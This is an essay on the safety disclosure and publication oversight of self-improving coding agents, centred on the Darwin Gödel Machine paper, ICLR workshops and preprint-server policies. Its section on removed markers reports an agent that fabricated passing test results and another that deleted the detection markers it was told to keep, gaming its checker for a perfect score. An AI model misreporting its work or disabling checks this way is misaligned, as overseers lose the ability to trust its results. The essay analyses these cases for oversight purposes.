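The AI Scientist runs experiments on other programs but does not modify its own code. In May 2025, several of its creators posted a preprint, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes coding agents that rewrite their own code over many rounds. They released the program along with the paper, which ICLR accepted for its 2026 conference. From the first version, the paper included a safety section and an account of an agent that had cheated on a test, although no ICLR rule specifically required either.

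The name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was beneficial. Such a proof is practically impossible for a real AI system, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a test. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

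### One round of the process

The process starts with a single agent, a language model with a small harness. The harness gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The agent can rewrite the harness but not the model.

At the start of each round, a search program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

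wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favors high scores, and the second favors agents that have few children. A childless agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely.

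Next, a language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. According to an appendix, the team used a separate model for this step, OpenAI's o1, because it reasoned better than the alternatives, although the main text gives the impression that the parent does this itself. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

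The child first attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder of the two benchmarks the strongest agents attempt another 140. A child that works enters the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children worked on the harder benchmark. Keeping the weaker ones helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

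### How much of the gain was recursive

SWE-bench, the harder benchmark, consists of real problems from software projects. Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent on all of Polyglot, it solved only 30.7%, against 14.2% for the initial agent. Some drop was likely, because when an agent is picked as the best of many on a small set of tasks, luck has usually raised its score. The SWE-bench result also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high.

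The improvements were sensible but ordinary. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, replace a specific piece of text, try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt, and take earlier attempts into account.

The authors compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
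| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version of the experiment, the initial agent made every edit. The process wasn't recursive, because the agents got better at coding but never took over the editing. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11, so recursion accounted for about a third of the total gain, and a search over harness designs produced the rest.

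Even that share is uncertain. The comparison held the number of rounds equal but not the spending. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas the version with a fixed editor and the one without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper does not report repeated runs on SWE-bench.

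The agent also cannot change the model's weights, the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, the o1 step or the benchmark. It gets better only at carrying out proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues present these limits as practical. They kept the search procedure fixed to save computing power, but point out that it is also code, which an agent could in principle edit. They suggest that a future version could rewrite the script that trains its model.

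### Containment and oversight

The team ran all agents in isolated sandboxes, with a strict time limit on each run. They confined self-improvement to editing the agent's own Python code for better benchmark scores, and they monitored scores and code changes. The archive records the parent and edits of every agent, so a person can trace a change to the round in which it first appeared. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post announcing the work, adds that the team strictly limited web access.

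The safety section does not give the length of the time limits or explain how the team restricted the network, and a full sandboxing disclosure should include both. An appendix reproduces the instructions for the command tool, which tell the agent that it has no internet access but can install common software packages from a mirror. This is useful, but an instruction would not stop an agent if the network were open.

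The abstract lists human oversight among the precautions, but the paper also says that the system evaluated self-modifications without human intervention, so people supervised the process without approving each change. During a two-week run, many descendants could inherit a bad edit before anyone noticed it.

The README in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository warns users that they will be running untrusted code written by a model. It calls overtly malicious actions highly unlikely "under our current settings and with the models we use," but says the code may still behave destructively. The setup instructions use Docker, which runs code in containers, so users get some isolation by default, whereas users of The AI Scientist had to arrange it themselves.

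### The agent that removed the markers

In the most revealing experiment, described in an appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run a test that it had not run, and made up a passing result. This happened when it had a long history of earlier steps to work from. According to Sakana AI, the made-up result then became part of the agent's context, and the agent proceeded as if its code had passed.

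The team tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this fault in its own agents. The harness put markers in the log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call, and a checking program lowered the agent's score. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding made-up tool calls, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The team ran 150 rounds and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks.

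One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried deleting made-up calls from the model's output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. This left the checking program with nothing to detect but did not fix the original fault.

The sandbox did not prevent this, because everything happened inside it. The markers were in code the agent was allowed to edit, so they had the same weakness as a time limit in an editable file. The team did hide the checking program, and found that agents cheated more often when it was visible. The paper suggests exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

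If the team had looked only at scores, they would have reported the cheating agent as their best result. They caught the cheating by examining the agent's edits, which was easy because there were only two. Examining hundreds would be much harder, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to understand.

The main experiments carried a similar risk. When o1 looked for improvements on SWE-bench, its prompt included the benchmark's private tests, so it could have passed answers on to the agent. The paper discloses this too and reports that manual inspection of logs and edits found no sign of it. It also argues that improvements tied to particular tests would not have carried over to other models. On SWE-bench the improvements did carry over: with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best discovered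 agent 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the gain was only about one point with either of two other models.

This disclosure answers most of the kinds of questions readers had to ask about the AI Scientist's time limits. It describes the instruction, reproduces the edit and states that the attempt succeeded. The paper does not report how many agents cheated, or how much more often they cheated when the checking program was visible. But the README links to the model outputs from the paper's experiments, so an outsider could try to count the cases.

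The cheating was easy to miss in the paper, however. In the May 2025 version, the safety section mentions the experiment only as a sign that self-improvement could make AI safer, and reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior. That may be literally true, since removing a marker harms nobody, but readers could learn that an agent had disobeyed an instruction and defeated a check only from an appendix some 60 pages in. Sakana AI described the case much more prominently in the safety section of its post, with a picture of the edit, whereas for the AI Scientist the paper had given the better account.

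### From preprint to conference poster

As with the AI Scientist at Nature, peer review came too late to keep the method private. The paper, the code and the account of the cheating had been online for months before ICLR's reviewers saw the submission. About 2,200 GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked, the repository.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared at the conference as a poster, but its acceptance does not show whether any reviewer raised an ethics flag, asked about containment or objected to the release.

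The revisions are some indirect evidence of what the authors thought needed strengthening. The current version, from March 2026, adds the comparison in which the best agent is always the parent, the repeated Polyglot runs, and figures on how many children could still edit code. Authors often add such material to answer doubts about the strength of their results. These authors barely changed the account of the cheating, only correcting a word and explaining how to read the score. The current version also has an appendix that discusses safety further, where they say they are confident their work was never unsafe but that scaled-up versions could be.

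Reviewing was also unusually difficult that year. According to ICLR (2026), someone exploited OpenReview's API during the discussion period to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large subset of submissions. The organizers then received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. Reviewers therefore had more reason than usual not to raise awkward questions about any paper.

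### An earlier system and a later one

The idea of measuring how self-improving code behaves toward its sandbox is older than the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Eric Zelikman and three colleagues started with an improver, a short program that asks a language model for better solutions to a task. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also work on itself:

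Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which stays the same. The function û rates an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at editing itself.

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often model-generated code bypassed its sandbox. Zhang and colleagues described one evasion in detail but did not give a rate. A detailed case helps a developer see which weakness to repair, while a rate lets readers compare models or check whether a warning in the prompt reduces bypasses. Zelikman and colleagues' 2023 paper also shows that researchers could collect such a rate even when no conference asked for one.

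Zelikman and colleagues found that the model produced meaningful improvements less often when they replaced the scoring function's source code with a plain English description. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see the code that checked them. The systems and tasks were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that information that helps an agent improve may also help it cheat. A paper should therefore state what the agent could see of its evaluator.

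A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses a weakness in how the Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents. An agent's own score is an imperfect predictor of how good its descendants will be, since the best SWE-bench agent had two weak ancestors. The newer system instead rates an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, also presented at ICLR 2026, reports better results than earlier methods on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, with less computing time. An agent optimized with GPT-5 mini and then run with GPT-5 on another version of SWE-bench matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents. The developers also released their code.

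By the time the Darwin Gödel Machine paper reached its conference, another group of researchers had improved the part of the process that the agent could not edit. For someone deciding whether to publish a self-improvement method, the current cost of running it is therefore a poor guide to its later cost. Even in 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine was not especially expensive if a user chose a cheaper benchmark. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench but only about $5 on Polyglot.

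### Whether safety work has to come first

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), a preprint by Ivaxi Sheth, Jan Wehner, Sahar Abdelnabi, Ruta Binkyte and Mario Fritz, argues for more caution with open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new behaviors or solutions without a fixed end point. The current version of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper cites this preprint. The later version, accepted at ICML 2026, has a stronger title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

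Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended agent becomes less predictable as it moves away from its initial design, may become misaligned, and is difficult to control. An ordinary safety test examines a system at one moment, but an open-ended system may be quite different a hundred rounds later. The researchers therefore want evaluations that can detect risks emerging over long periods of autonomous exploration, and ways to monitor whether a system stays aligned as it changes. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where Abdelnabi works, summarizes the paper as a call for safety research to advance alongside capabilities. This is a weaker demand than the title's, because safety research can advance alongside capabilities without being finished first.

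The case of the removed markers supports the concern about misalignment, and suggests that the problem can appear sooner than an argument about long-term drift would imply. The cheating agent was only two edits away from the one the team had designed, and the cheating required only a marker the agent could edit and a score to raise.

Zhang and colleagues argue for pursuing this research now. In their view, the experiments stayed within safe limits because current models were not capable enough to be dangerous and the sandboxes worked. They also argue that safely automating AI development could bring its benefits much sooner, and that a self-improving system could be directed to improve its own safeguards. They say they wrote the safety section to raise awareness before such systems become more capable, and they call for a discussion that includes people outside the field. Such a discussion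 is easier if outsiders can examine a real system and its logs. People know about the removed markers only because the team ran the experiment and published what happened.

This is a good argument for doing the experiment and reporting the results, but a weaker one for releasing a program that anyone can run, because the authors' judgment that the work was safe depended partly on the models they used. Users can connect the harness to a stronger model, remove the time limits or let the agent edit the search procedure. The README's assurance about current settings and models does not cover those changes.

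Sheth and colleagues object to deployment, and it is debatable whether releasing research code counts. Zhang and colleagues did not offer the agent as a product or give it access to real systems, so on a narrow reading they deployed nothing. But someone who downloads the program and runs it for two weeks on a company's computers is deploying an open-ended agent, perhaps without any of the original team's monitoring. A useful rule would have to specify what a release must include for such users. A default time limit that the agent cannot change would help more than a warning.

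Releasing the Darwin Gödel Machine was defensible, because the agent could not train its model or change how the search worked. Other teams had already described self-modifying agents. Maxime Robeyns and two colleagues, for example, had posted a paper on a similar coding agent in April 2025. Zhang and colleagues approximated that team's approach by always choosing the best agent as the parent, and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored about 10 points higher than this approximation on SWE-bench. Withholding it would therefore have kept back only an improvement to a public method. The argument for release would be much weaker for a version that rewrote its own training script.

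### Who decided what to disclose

Disclosure of the cheating was voluntary. The Darwin Gödel Machine preprint described it before any conference reviewer had assessed the submission, and Sakana AI described it again in a post that was not peer reviewed. ICLR's general duty to report signs of system risks could cover an agent that disables a check, but the conference does not specify where or in how much detail to report them. The first version may also have been written with ICLR's expectations in mind, though omitting the case would have been easy to defend.

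The researchers had their own reasons to include the failed check. Readers would expect a paper on self-improvement to discuss safety, and the failure was an interesting result that supported their argument against optimizing a single measure.

A rule requiring authors to mention the cheating in the main text and count the cases could have improved even this disclosure. Such a rule would matter more for papers in which containment is a side issue, such as the Nature paper on the AI Scientist.

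## The 2026 ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement

On April 26, 2026, ICLR hosted a one-day workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro. The organizers set several conditions for submissions. They could also have asked every author to explain how they had contained their system, but did not. NeurIPS, ICML and the main ICLR conference did not ask for this either.

The magazine Foom, in an article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the 2026 workshop the first formal one explicitly focused on recursive self-improvement and reported that the organizers expected more than 500 people. A year earlier, ICLR had held a workshop on a related subject, self-improving foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. The topics in its call for papers and author guide included synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the limits of self-improvement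 training, but not safety.

The ICLR workshop's site lists nine committee members. Mingchen Zhuge of KAUST, a Saudi university, was the first contact. Another member was Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after his theoretical Gödel machine. Six of the nine worked at least partly for companies, including ByteDance, Google DeepMind, Tencent and Meta. Tencent and Meta also sponsored the event. Jeff Clune, who helped create both the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, gave an invited talk. He has defended his choice of subject in the essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

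### The call and its rules

The organizers wrote that models could already diagnose their own failures, critique their behavior and modify external tools. They thought the field now needed methods and evaluations that would make self-improvement "measurable, reliable, and deployable."

The organizers sorted contributions by six "lenses." The first four cover what changes in a system, when it changes, what produces the change and where the system operates. The fifth covers alignment, security and safety, and the sixth covers evaluation. The two examples under safety are long-horizon stability, meaning whether a system stays reliable over many rounds, and regression risk, the chance that an update makes it worse. The organizers did not mention agents that evade their sandboxes, a problem that would fit under this lens, but they did invite work on rollback, or restoring an earlier version after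 a bad update.

The abstract on ICLR's own website lists only five lenses and does not mention safety. In it, the organizers promise to discuss how to "design, evaluate, and govern these loops without hand-waving." On the workshop's site, they recommend seven pages and papers, including AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. None of the seven is about safety.

The workshop was non-archival, so an accepted paper did not count as a formal publication and its authors could still submit it elsewhere. Review was single-blind, meaning reviewers knew who had written a paper but authors did not know who was reviewing it. Authors had to disclose all funding sources for the research.

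The organizers banned AI-generated papers. They allowed AI-generated artifacts, such as demos, systems and experiments, if authors clearly disclosed them, and they applied ICLR's policy on the use of language models. An agent could therefore have run every experiment in a human-written paper. The ban settled the question of authorship that the AI Scientist had raised at another ICLR workshop the year before, but it did not limit which methods this workshop publicized.

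The published instructions do not require a statement on safety, containment or broader impact. A team had to name its funders, but unless the OpenReview submission form asked about these topics, it could submit a paper on a self-modifying agent without describing the agent's sandbox. Neither the rule on artifacts nor ICLR's statement on AI use covers how an agent behaved.

### What the workshop accepted

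The organizers accepted 110 papers: 4 talks, 21 spotlights, 75 posters and 10 short papers. The table leaves out two of the talks and sorts the other 108 papers into one group each, based on their titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers* and the conference program. Papers whose titles indicate a benchmark, a theory, a position or a finding about existing methods count as tests and analysis. Papers whose titles indicate misbehavior, drift away from intended goals or tampering with safeguards count as safety. The rest count as methods unless they are borderline.

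| Subject, judged by title | Papers |
|---|---|
| Methods for building or improving a system | 81 |
| Tests, theory and other analysis | 20 |
| Safety and oversight | 3 |
| Borderline safety: making models forget data, and social bias | 4 |

The three clear safety papers are *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, *SAHOO* and *TamperBench*, which tests how well a model's safeguards withstand fine-tuning and tampering. No title mentions governance, containment or sandboxing. About half a dozen papers could fit under either methods or analysis, but even counted generously, only seven of the 108 are safety papers.

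Titles are a crude guide to a paper's content, since a methods paper may discuss safety at length. *Darwin Gödel Machine* would have counted as a methods paper despite its safety section. Two of the analysis papers examine whether verifiers are reliable, which also matters for oversight. The small share of safety papers is typical of the field. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, theory, limits and safety together made up only about 5% of the papers.

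Some safety researchers could have chosen other workshops. ICLR scheduled *Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond* for the same day and hours, and *Lifelong Agents*, which combined self-improvement with long-term alignment, met in room 101 C while the self-improvement workshop met in 101 D. A paper on containing agents might well have gone to one of those, which makes the low count less damning. But the schedule also separated people who build self-improving systems from people who study agent safety.

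Of the accepted papers, *SAHOO* (2026) deals most directly with controlling the improvement process. It proposes a Goal Drift Index, which combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution to detect when a system is drifting from its intended goals. The framework also checks fixed constraints, estimates when further rounds of improvement become risky, and measures the trade-off between capability and alignment. The researchers report that in tests on three types of task, quality improved consistently while alignment remained stable.

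The paper treats each constraint as either satisfied or violated, and says that the drift detector's robustness to adversaries still needs study. A detector that looks for broad changes might miss an edit as small as the one an agent made when it removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers. An agent that could edit the detector might also disable it.

*PostTrainBench*, a talk in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), tests whether agents can automate the post-training of language models. This task is much closer to an AI system building its successor than what most of the accepted work studies. A benchmark like this lets outsiders track progress toward automated AI research, but it also gives developers a target to optimize for.

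*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* challenges the need for elaborate program searches like AlphaEvolve's. If simpler methods do about as well, publishing a new evolutionary search adds less to what readers can already do. Other accepted papers, such as one on estimating depth in video, have little obvious connection to recursive self-improvement.

### The dispute over holding it

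David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal and the AI institute Mila, told Foom before the workshop that it was "unconscionable." He thought researchers were treating self-improvement like an obscure mathematics problem, and that this showed how little the field cared about its effect on society.

His objection could be extended to say that a workshop can make a hazardous subject respectable. Doctoral students can list an accepted paper on their CVs, and this workshop also had prizes, well-known speakers and corporate sponsors. Newcomers learn from such events what their colleagues expect a paper to include, so if nobody asks about containment, they may reasonably conclude that it is optional.

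In their abstract for ICLR, the workshop's organizers wrote that agents were already rewriting their own code and prompts, scientific pipelines were scheduling continual fine-tuning, and robotics systems were patching their controllers with live data. A boycott of the subject would not have stopped any of this. The organizers argued that researchers needed to work out how to build, evaluate and govern these self-improvement loops as they moved from laboratories into production, and wanted to ground the discussion in "practical, auditable deployment settings."

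Zhuge gave Foom a different defense. He agreed that the organizers could make the emphasis on safety clearer, because nobody wants increasingly strong AI to get out of control. But he thought recursive self-improvement was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. He added that research on its safety would be very welcome. Foom reported that the proposal and website said little about safety, so the organizers may have added the safety lens to the site after this exchange.

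The two defenses are in tension, because people need ways to control loops that are already in production, while an early stage suggests there is still time. Both can be true if the deployed loops are narrow and only runaway improvement is distant. But narrow loops also go wrong, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers, and their developers need to know how this happens.

Krueger's objection is stronger as a criticism of how the organizers ran the workshop than as a reason not to hold it. Researchers were already posting hundreds of papers on self-improvement every quarter, so the field hardly depended on the workshop. The 20 papers of tests and analysis give some support to the organizers' promise to help measure self-improvement loops, but there is much less support for their promise to help govern them.

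Neither side had a well-developed forecast. Foom noted that researchers had largely not updated the older warnings about self-improvement to reflect how companies now develop AI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), Vincent Conitzer argued that people still lacked clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, even though AI companies were starting to pursue it. Conitzer also analyzed how one party should decide whether to start the process when another party faces the same choice.

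### Conditions a workshop can set

ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes workshops as informal venues for work in progress and makes the organizers responsible for participation and content. Organizers can therefore try a rule that would be hard to introduce at the main conference. There, a new question on a form would go to thousands of authors whose work has nothing to do with self-improvement, unless the program chairs could define which papers it covers. Authors who submit to a workshop on self-improvement have already decided that their papers belong there.

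The organizers in Rio could have asked every author about containment and any attempts to exceed limits. The researchers estimating depth in video could have answered in one line. Reviewers who work on self-improvement would judge the answers better than an ethics reviewer who specializes in privacy. The workshop planned two best-paper awards and several others, so the organizers could have reserved one for the most informative account of a failure.

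Such a rule would have limited force. Many authors would already have posted a preprint, and a non-archival workshop has no formal publication to revoke if an answer later proves false. Authors who dislike the questions can also submit elsewhere, so a workshop that asked more than its competitors might lose the teams with the most to disclose. At least 60 of the proposals for ICML's 2026 workshops had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*).

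The conferences could reduce that problem through their choice of workshops. ICML accepted 44 of 247 proposals, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid ones, so either could have favored organizers who planned to ask about containment. NeurIPS asked its reviewers to consider each proposal's broader impacts, but the criteria it listed, such as originality and the potential for high impact, concern a workshop's quality and influence, not the harm that might follow from the research.

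### Later workshops

Neither ICML nor NeurIPS accepted a 2026 workshop with recursive self-improvement in its title, though several of their workshops cover related topics. ICML's July program included *Toward Self-Evolving Scientific Agents*, on AI for mathematics, and *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, whose subtitle refers to reproducible triggers and verified fixes. *Agents in the Wild*, the safety workshop that ran alongside the ICLR workshop in Rio, is on both conferences' programs.

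The closest successor is NeurIPS's *Workshop for Autonomous Machine Learning Research*, in Sydney on December 11, 2026. Sherry Yang, who helped organize the Rio workshop, is among the speakers. NeurIPS lists the schedule without an abstract, so the organizers' approach to safety is unclear.

The call for papers for *AI for Meta-Science*, a NeurIPS workshop in Paris, differs from the Rio workshop's. Its organizers invited papers on how to evaluate AI scientists, verify machine-generated results and govern AI-accelerated science. They also created a track for position papers, open to philosophers, lawyers and policy specialists, and told authors to engage seriously with opposing views. But they focus on how AI affects peer review, credit and funding, and do not list the containment of research agents as a topic.

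The most demanding rules appear in *AutoResearch 2026*, a proposal for a NeurIPS workshop. The conference's list of accepted workshops does not include one under that name. In a track for research done mainly by AI agents, authors would have to identify the system they used, supply its logs, code and prompts, and disclose how closely people had supervised it. Readers could check those records for an edited time limit or a removed marker. But these requirements would not apply to the other track, for research led by people, where a team would normally submit a paper about a self-modifying agent it had built.

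## Preprint servers and OpenReview: what they screen and what they can take back

A self-improvement paper usually appears on arXiv before any conference has assessed it. arXiv's moderators check every submission before it is announced, mainly to confirm that it is a genuine research paper in the right category. They could in principle stop a hazardous method before it spread, but arXiv's rules do not tell them to consider whether a paper is dangerous.

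### How arXiv moderates a submission

Researchers posting to a section of arXiv for the first time need an endorsement from an established author in the field. Until January 2026, an email address from a university or other reputable institution was enough, but arXiv tightened the rule to reduce fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space. Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, and check that the paper suits the subject area. arXiv does not expect them to read it in detail or confirm that it is correct. Most experienced machine learning researchers are exempt because they have already posted in the same section.

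A volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field then looks at the submission. In *moderating principles* (2022), an arXiv moderator writes that the main duty is to check that a document meets the minimum standards of a scholarly article and belongs in its subject class. The moderator adds that a preprint repository exists to distribute papers openly, not to vet their quality.

arXiv's current rules give moderators more discretion than that. They can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, contains plagiarized or falsified material, or needs substantial revision. *Policies for specific content types* adds a list of things arXiv does not normally accept, including opinion pieces, research proposals, patent applications and undergraduate research. Moderators can also move a paper to another category. Authors can appeal, but may first have to get the paper accepted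 by a conventional journal.

arXiv's moderation rules and list of content types do not mention dual-use research or harm to the public. Their closest rule on harmful content covers images likely to cause offense. arXiv reserves the right to decline or remove anything, so it could refuse a hazardous paper, but the rules give a moderator worried about a self-modifying agent no test to apply and no expert to consult.

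### Rules for AI-generated submissions

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since late 2025, each time because of the quantity or quality of submissions. In October 2025, it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, and language models had made them easy to produce. Moderators had always accepted such papers at their discretion, so arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology, are unaffected, according to The Decoder.

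The change means that a position paper arguing for limits on methods for agents that rewrite their own code must pass peer review before it can be posted on arXiv, while a paper presenting a new method of this kind can be posted immediately.

arXiv lets authors use AI tools but requires them to report significant use, and it holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for all of it. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as invented references, risk a one-year suspension. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said the evidence had to be incontrovertible. After the suspension, some authors may submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until they have done so three times.

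Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although October is a day longer and the daily average rose by only about 1%.

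### How bioRxiv and medRxiv check for hazards

The preprint servers for biology and medicine, bioRxiv and medRxiv, do screen papers for danger. Richard Sever, who helped found both, listed the screening questions in slides for the US government's biosecurity advisory board, published by NIH (2023). Most resemble arXiv's, such as whether the submission is research and whether it is plagiarized, but the last is "Is it dangerous?" The areas of concern in the slides include vaccine safety, drug regimens, the transmission of infectious disease, and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

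openRxiv, which runs both servers, says in *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) that dedicated human experts screen potential dual-use research, including purely computational work with biosecurity risks. Staff make the final decision with help from outside scientists and automated tools, and authors can appeal. Staff sometimes decide that a paper would be better shared after peer review. This is milder than calling the paper too dangerous to publish, because it leaves that judgment to a journal with more time and more reviewers.

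During the COVID-19 pandemic, the servers also stopped accepting treatment predictions based only on computation, according to *The Story behind the Science*, a history of the two servers. They had received many dubious computational papers predicting that existing medicines would work against the virus, and the people running the servers worried that the public would rush to buy those medicines. Screeners could apply the rule without judging each prediction, though it must have kept out some good work.

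openRxiv does not say how many papers its hazard check has stopped. The record of journals suggests that the number is small. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* reports that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject a submission on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reviews some of the best-known disputes, over the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, experiments on bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox. In each case, the editors and advisers ultimately favored publication. A preprint server may stop more papers than a journal does, since it can tell authors to wait without rejecting the work, but nobody outside can check this without figures.

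In 2017, *Preprinting Microbiology* called on preprint servers to adopt transparent policies on dual-use research. In 2022, *Biosecurity in an age of open science* searched the public policies of bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv for terms such as "dual-use" and "dangerous." It found that all three screened submissions before posting but differed in what they screened for. It also cited an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening or moderation before making a paper public.

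### Why the order matters

Conference ethics review could make up for arXiv's lack of a hazard check only if it happened before the preprint was posted. NeurIPS does not reject papers for having a preprint, saying it wants authors to have a public date stamp and share their work promptly. ICLR allows authors to post on arXiv even during review. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper is an example of how long the gap between preprint and review can be.

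| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The team posts the preprint and releases the code |
| Autumn 2025 | ICLR's reviewers get their first chance to raise an ethics flag |
| March 2026 | The team posts the current version of the preprint |
| April 2026 | The paper appears at ICLR as a poster |

The method was public for about 11 months before the conference. Even a team that waits until the paper deadline to post its preprint makes the work public before the reviews are out. For ICLR 2027, the paper deadline was September 16, 2026, reviews came out on October 29, and decisions are due on December 9. A preprint posted on the day of the deadline was public for six weeks before reviews came out, and will have been public for 12 weeks by the time of the decision.

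Authors have good reasons not to wait. *Pandemic preprints* (The BMJ, 2021), which openRxiv cites as its screening policy, argues that preprints let experts analyze and build on findings months or years earlier. Authors who wait can also lose credit for a discovery. NeurIPS 2026 generally did not penalize a paper for resembling work that had appeared online after March 1, 2026, but it counted earlier preprints as prior work. If a cautious team delayed its paper by a year, a rival's preprint could therefore make the paper look unoriginal.

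### What an author can take back

An author can delete an arXiv submission before arXiv announces it. After that, according to *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal only adds a new version marked as withdrawn, and the full text of earlier versions stays available through links on the same page. *Submission Version Availability* says that arXiv treats each public version as a permanent part of the scientific record, partly so that readers can verify who had an idea first.

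arXiv considers a request for complete removal only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the license. A company might therefore be able to get a paper removed because an employee had posted it without permission, while a university researcher who discovered that a paper was dangerous would have no listed ground for asking. arXiv could still use its general right to remove content.

Withdrawal may draw attention to a hazard. The author has to give a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly. If the reason is that a method lets an agent disable its limits, readers learn from the notice what the earlier version contains and can follow a link to it from the same page. *WithdrarXiv* (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024) collects more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers with the authors' comments, so anyone looking for such papers could also search in bulk.

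Permanence is a policy choice by arXiv, and not all preprint servers share it. bioRxiv and medRxiv also keep papers except in extraordinary circumstances, according to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), but Sever's slides list biosecurity as a reason for a takedown. On the Open Science Framework (OSF), a general research platform, withdrawal removes the content and leaves only basic details such as the title and authors (*Withdrawing a Preprint*). SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists, lets authors remove a paper from its library and from search engines (*How do I remove my paper from SSRN?*).

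ICLR and NeurIPS both use OpenReview, which applies each conference's rules. If authors withdraw an ICLR 2027 paper before the submission deadline, OpenReview deletes it. If they withdraw it later, it moves to a public section for withdrawn papers and their names appear immediately. ICLR also makes rejected papers public and names their authors. In a post on its submission policies, ICLR argues that people who ask others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to put their names to it whatever the outcome. The policy is a reasonable way to discourage careless submissions, but it makes no exception for authors who withdraw a paper out of caution.

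| Place and stage | What the authors can do | What stays public there |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, before announcement | Delete the submission | Nothing |
| arXiv, after announcement | Mark the paper as withdrawn | All earlier versions and the reason |
| ICLR 2027, before the deadline | Withdraw the paper | Nothing |
| ICLR 2027, after the deadline | Withdraw the paper until the decision | The paper and the authors' names |
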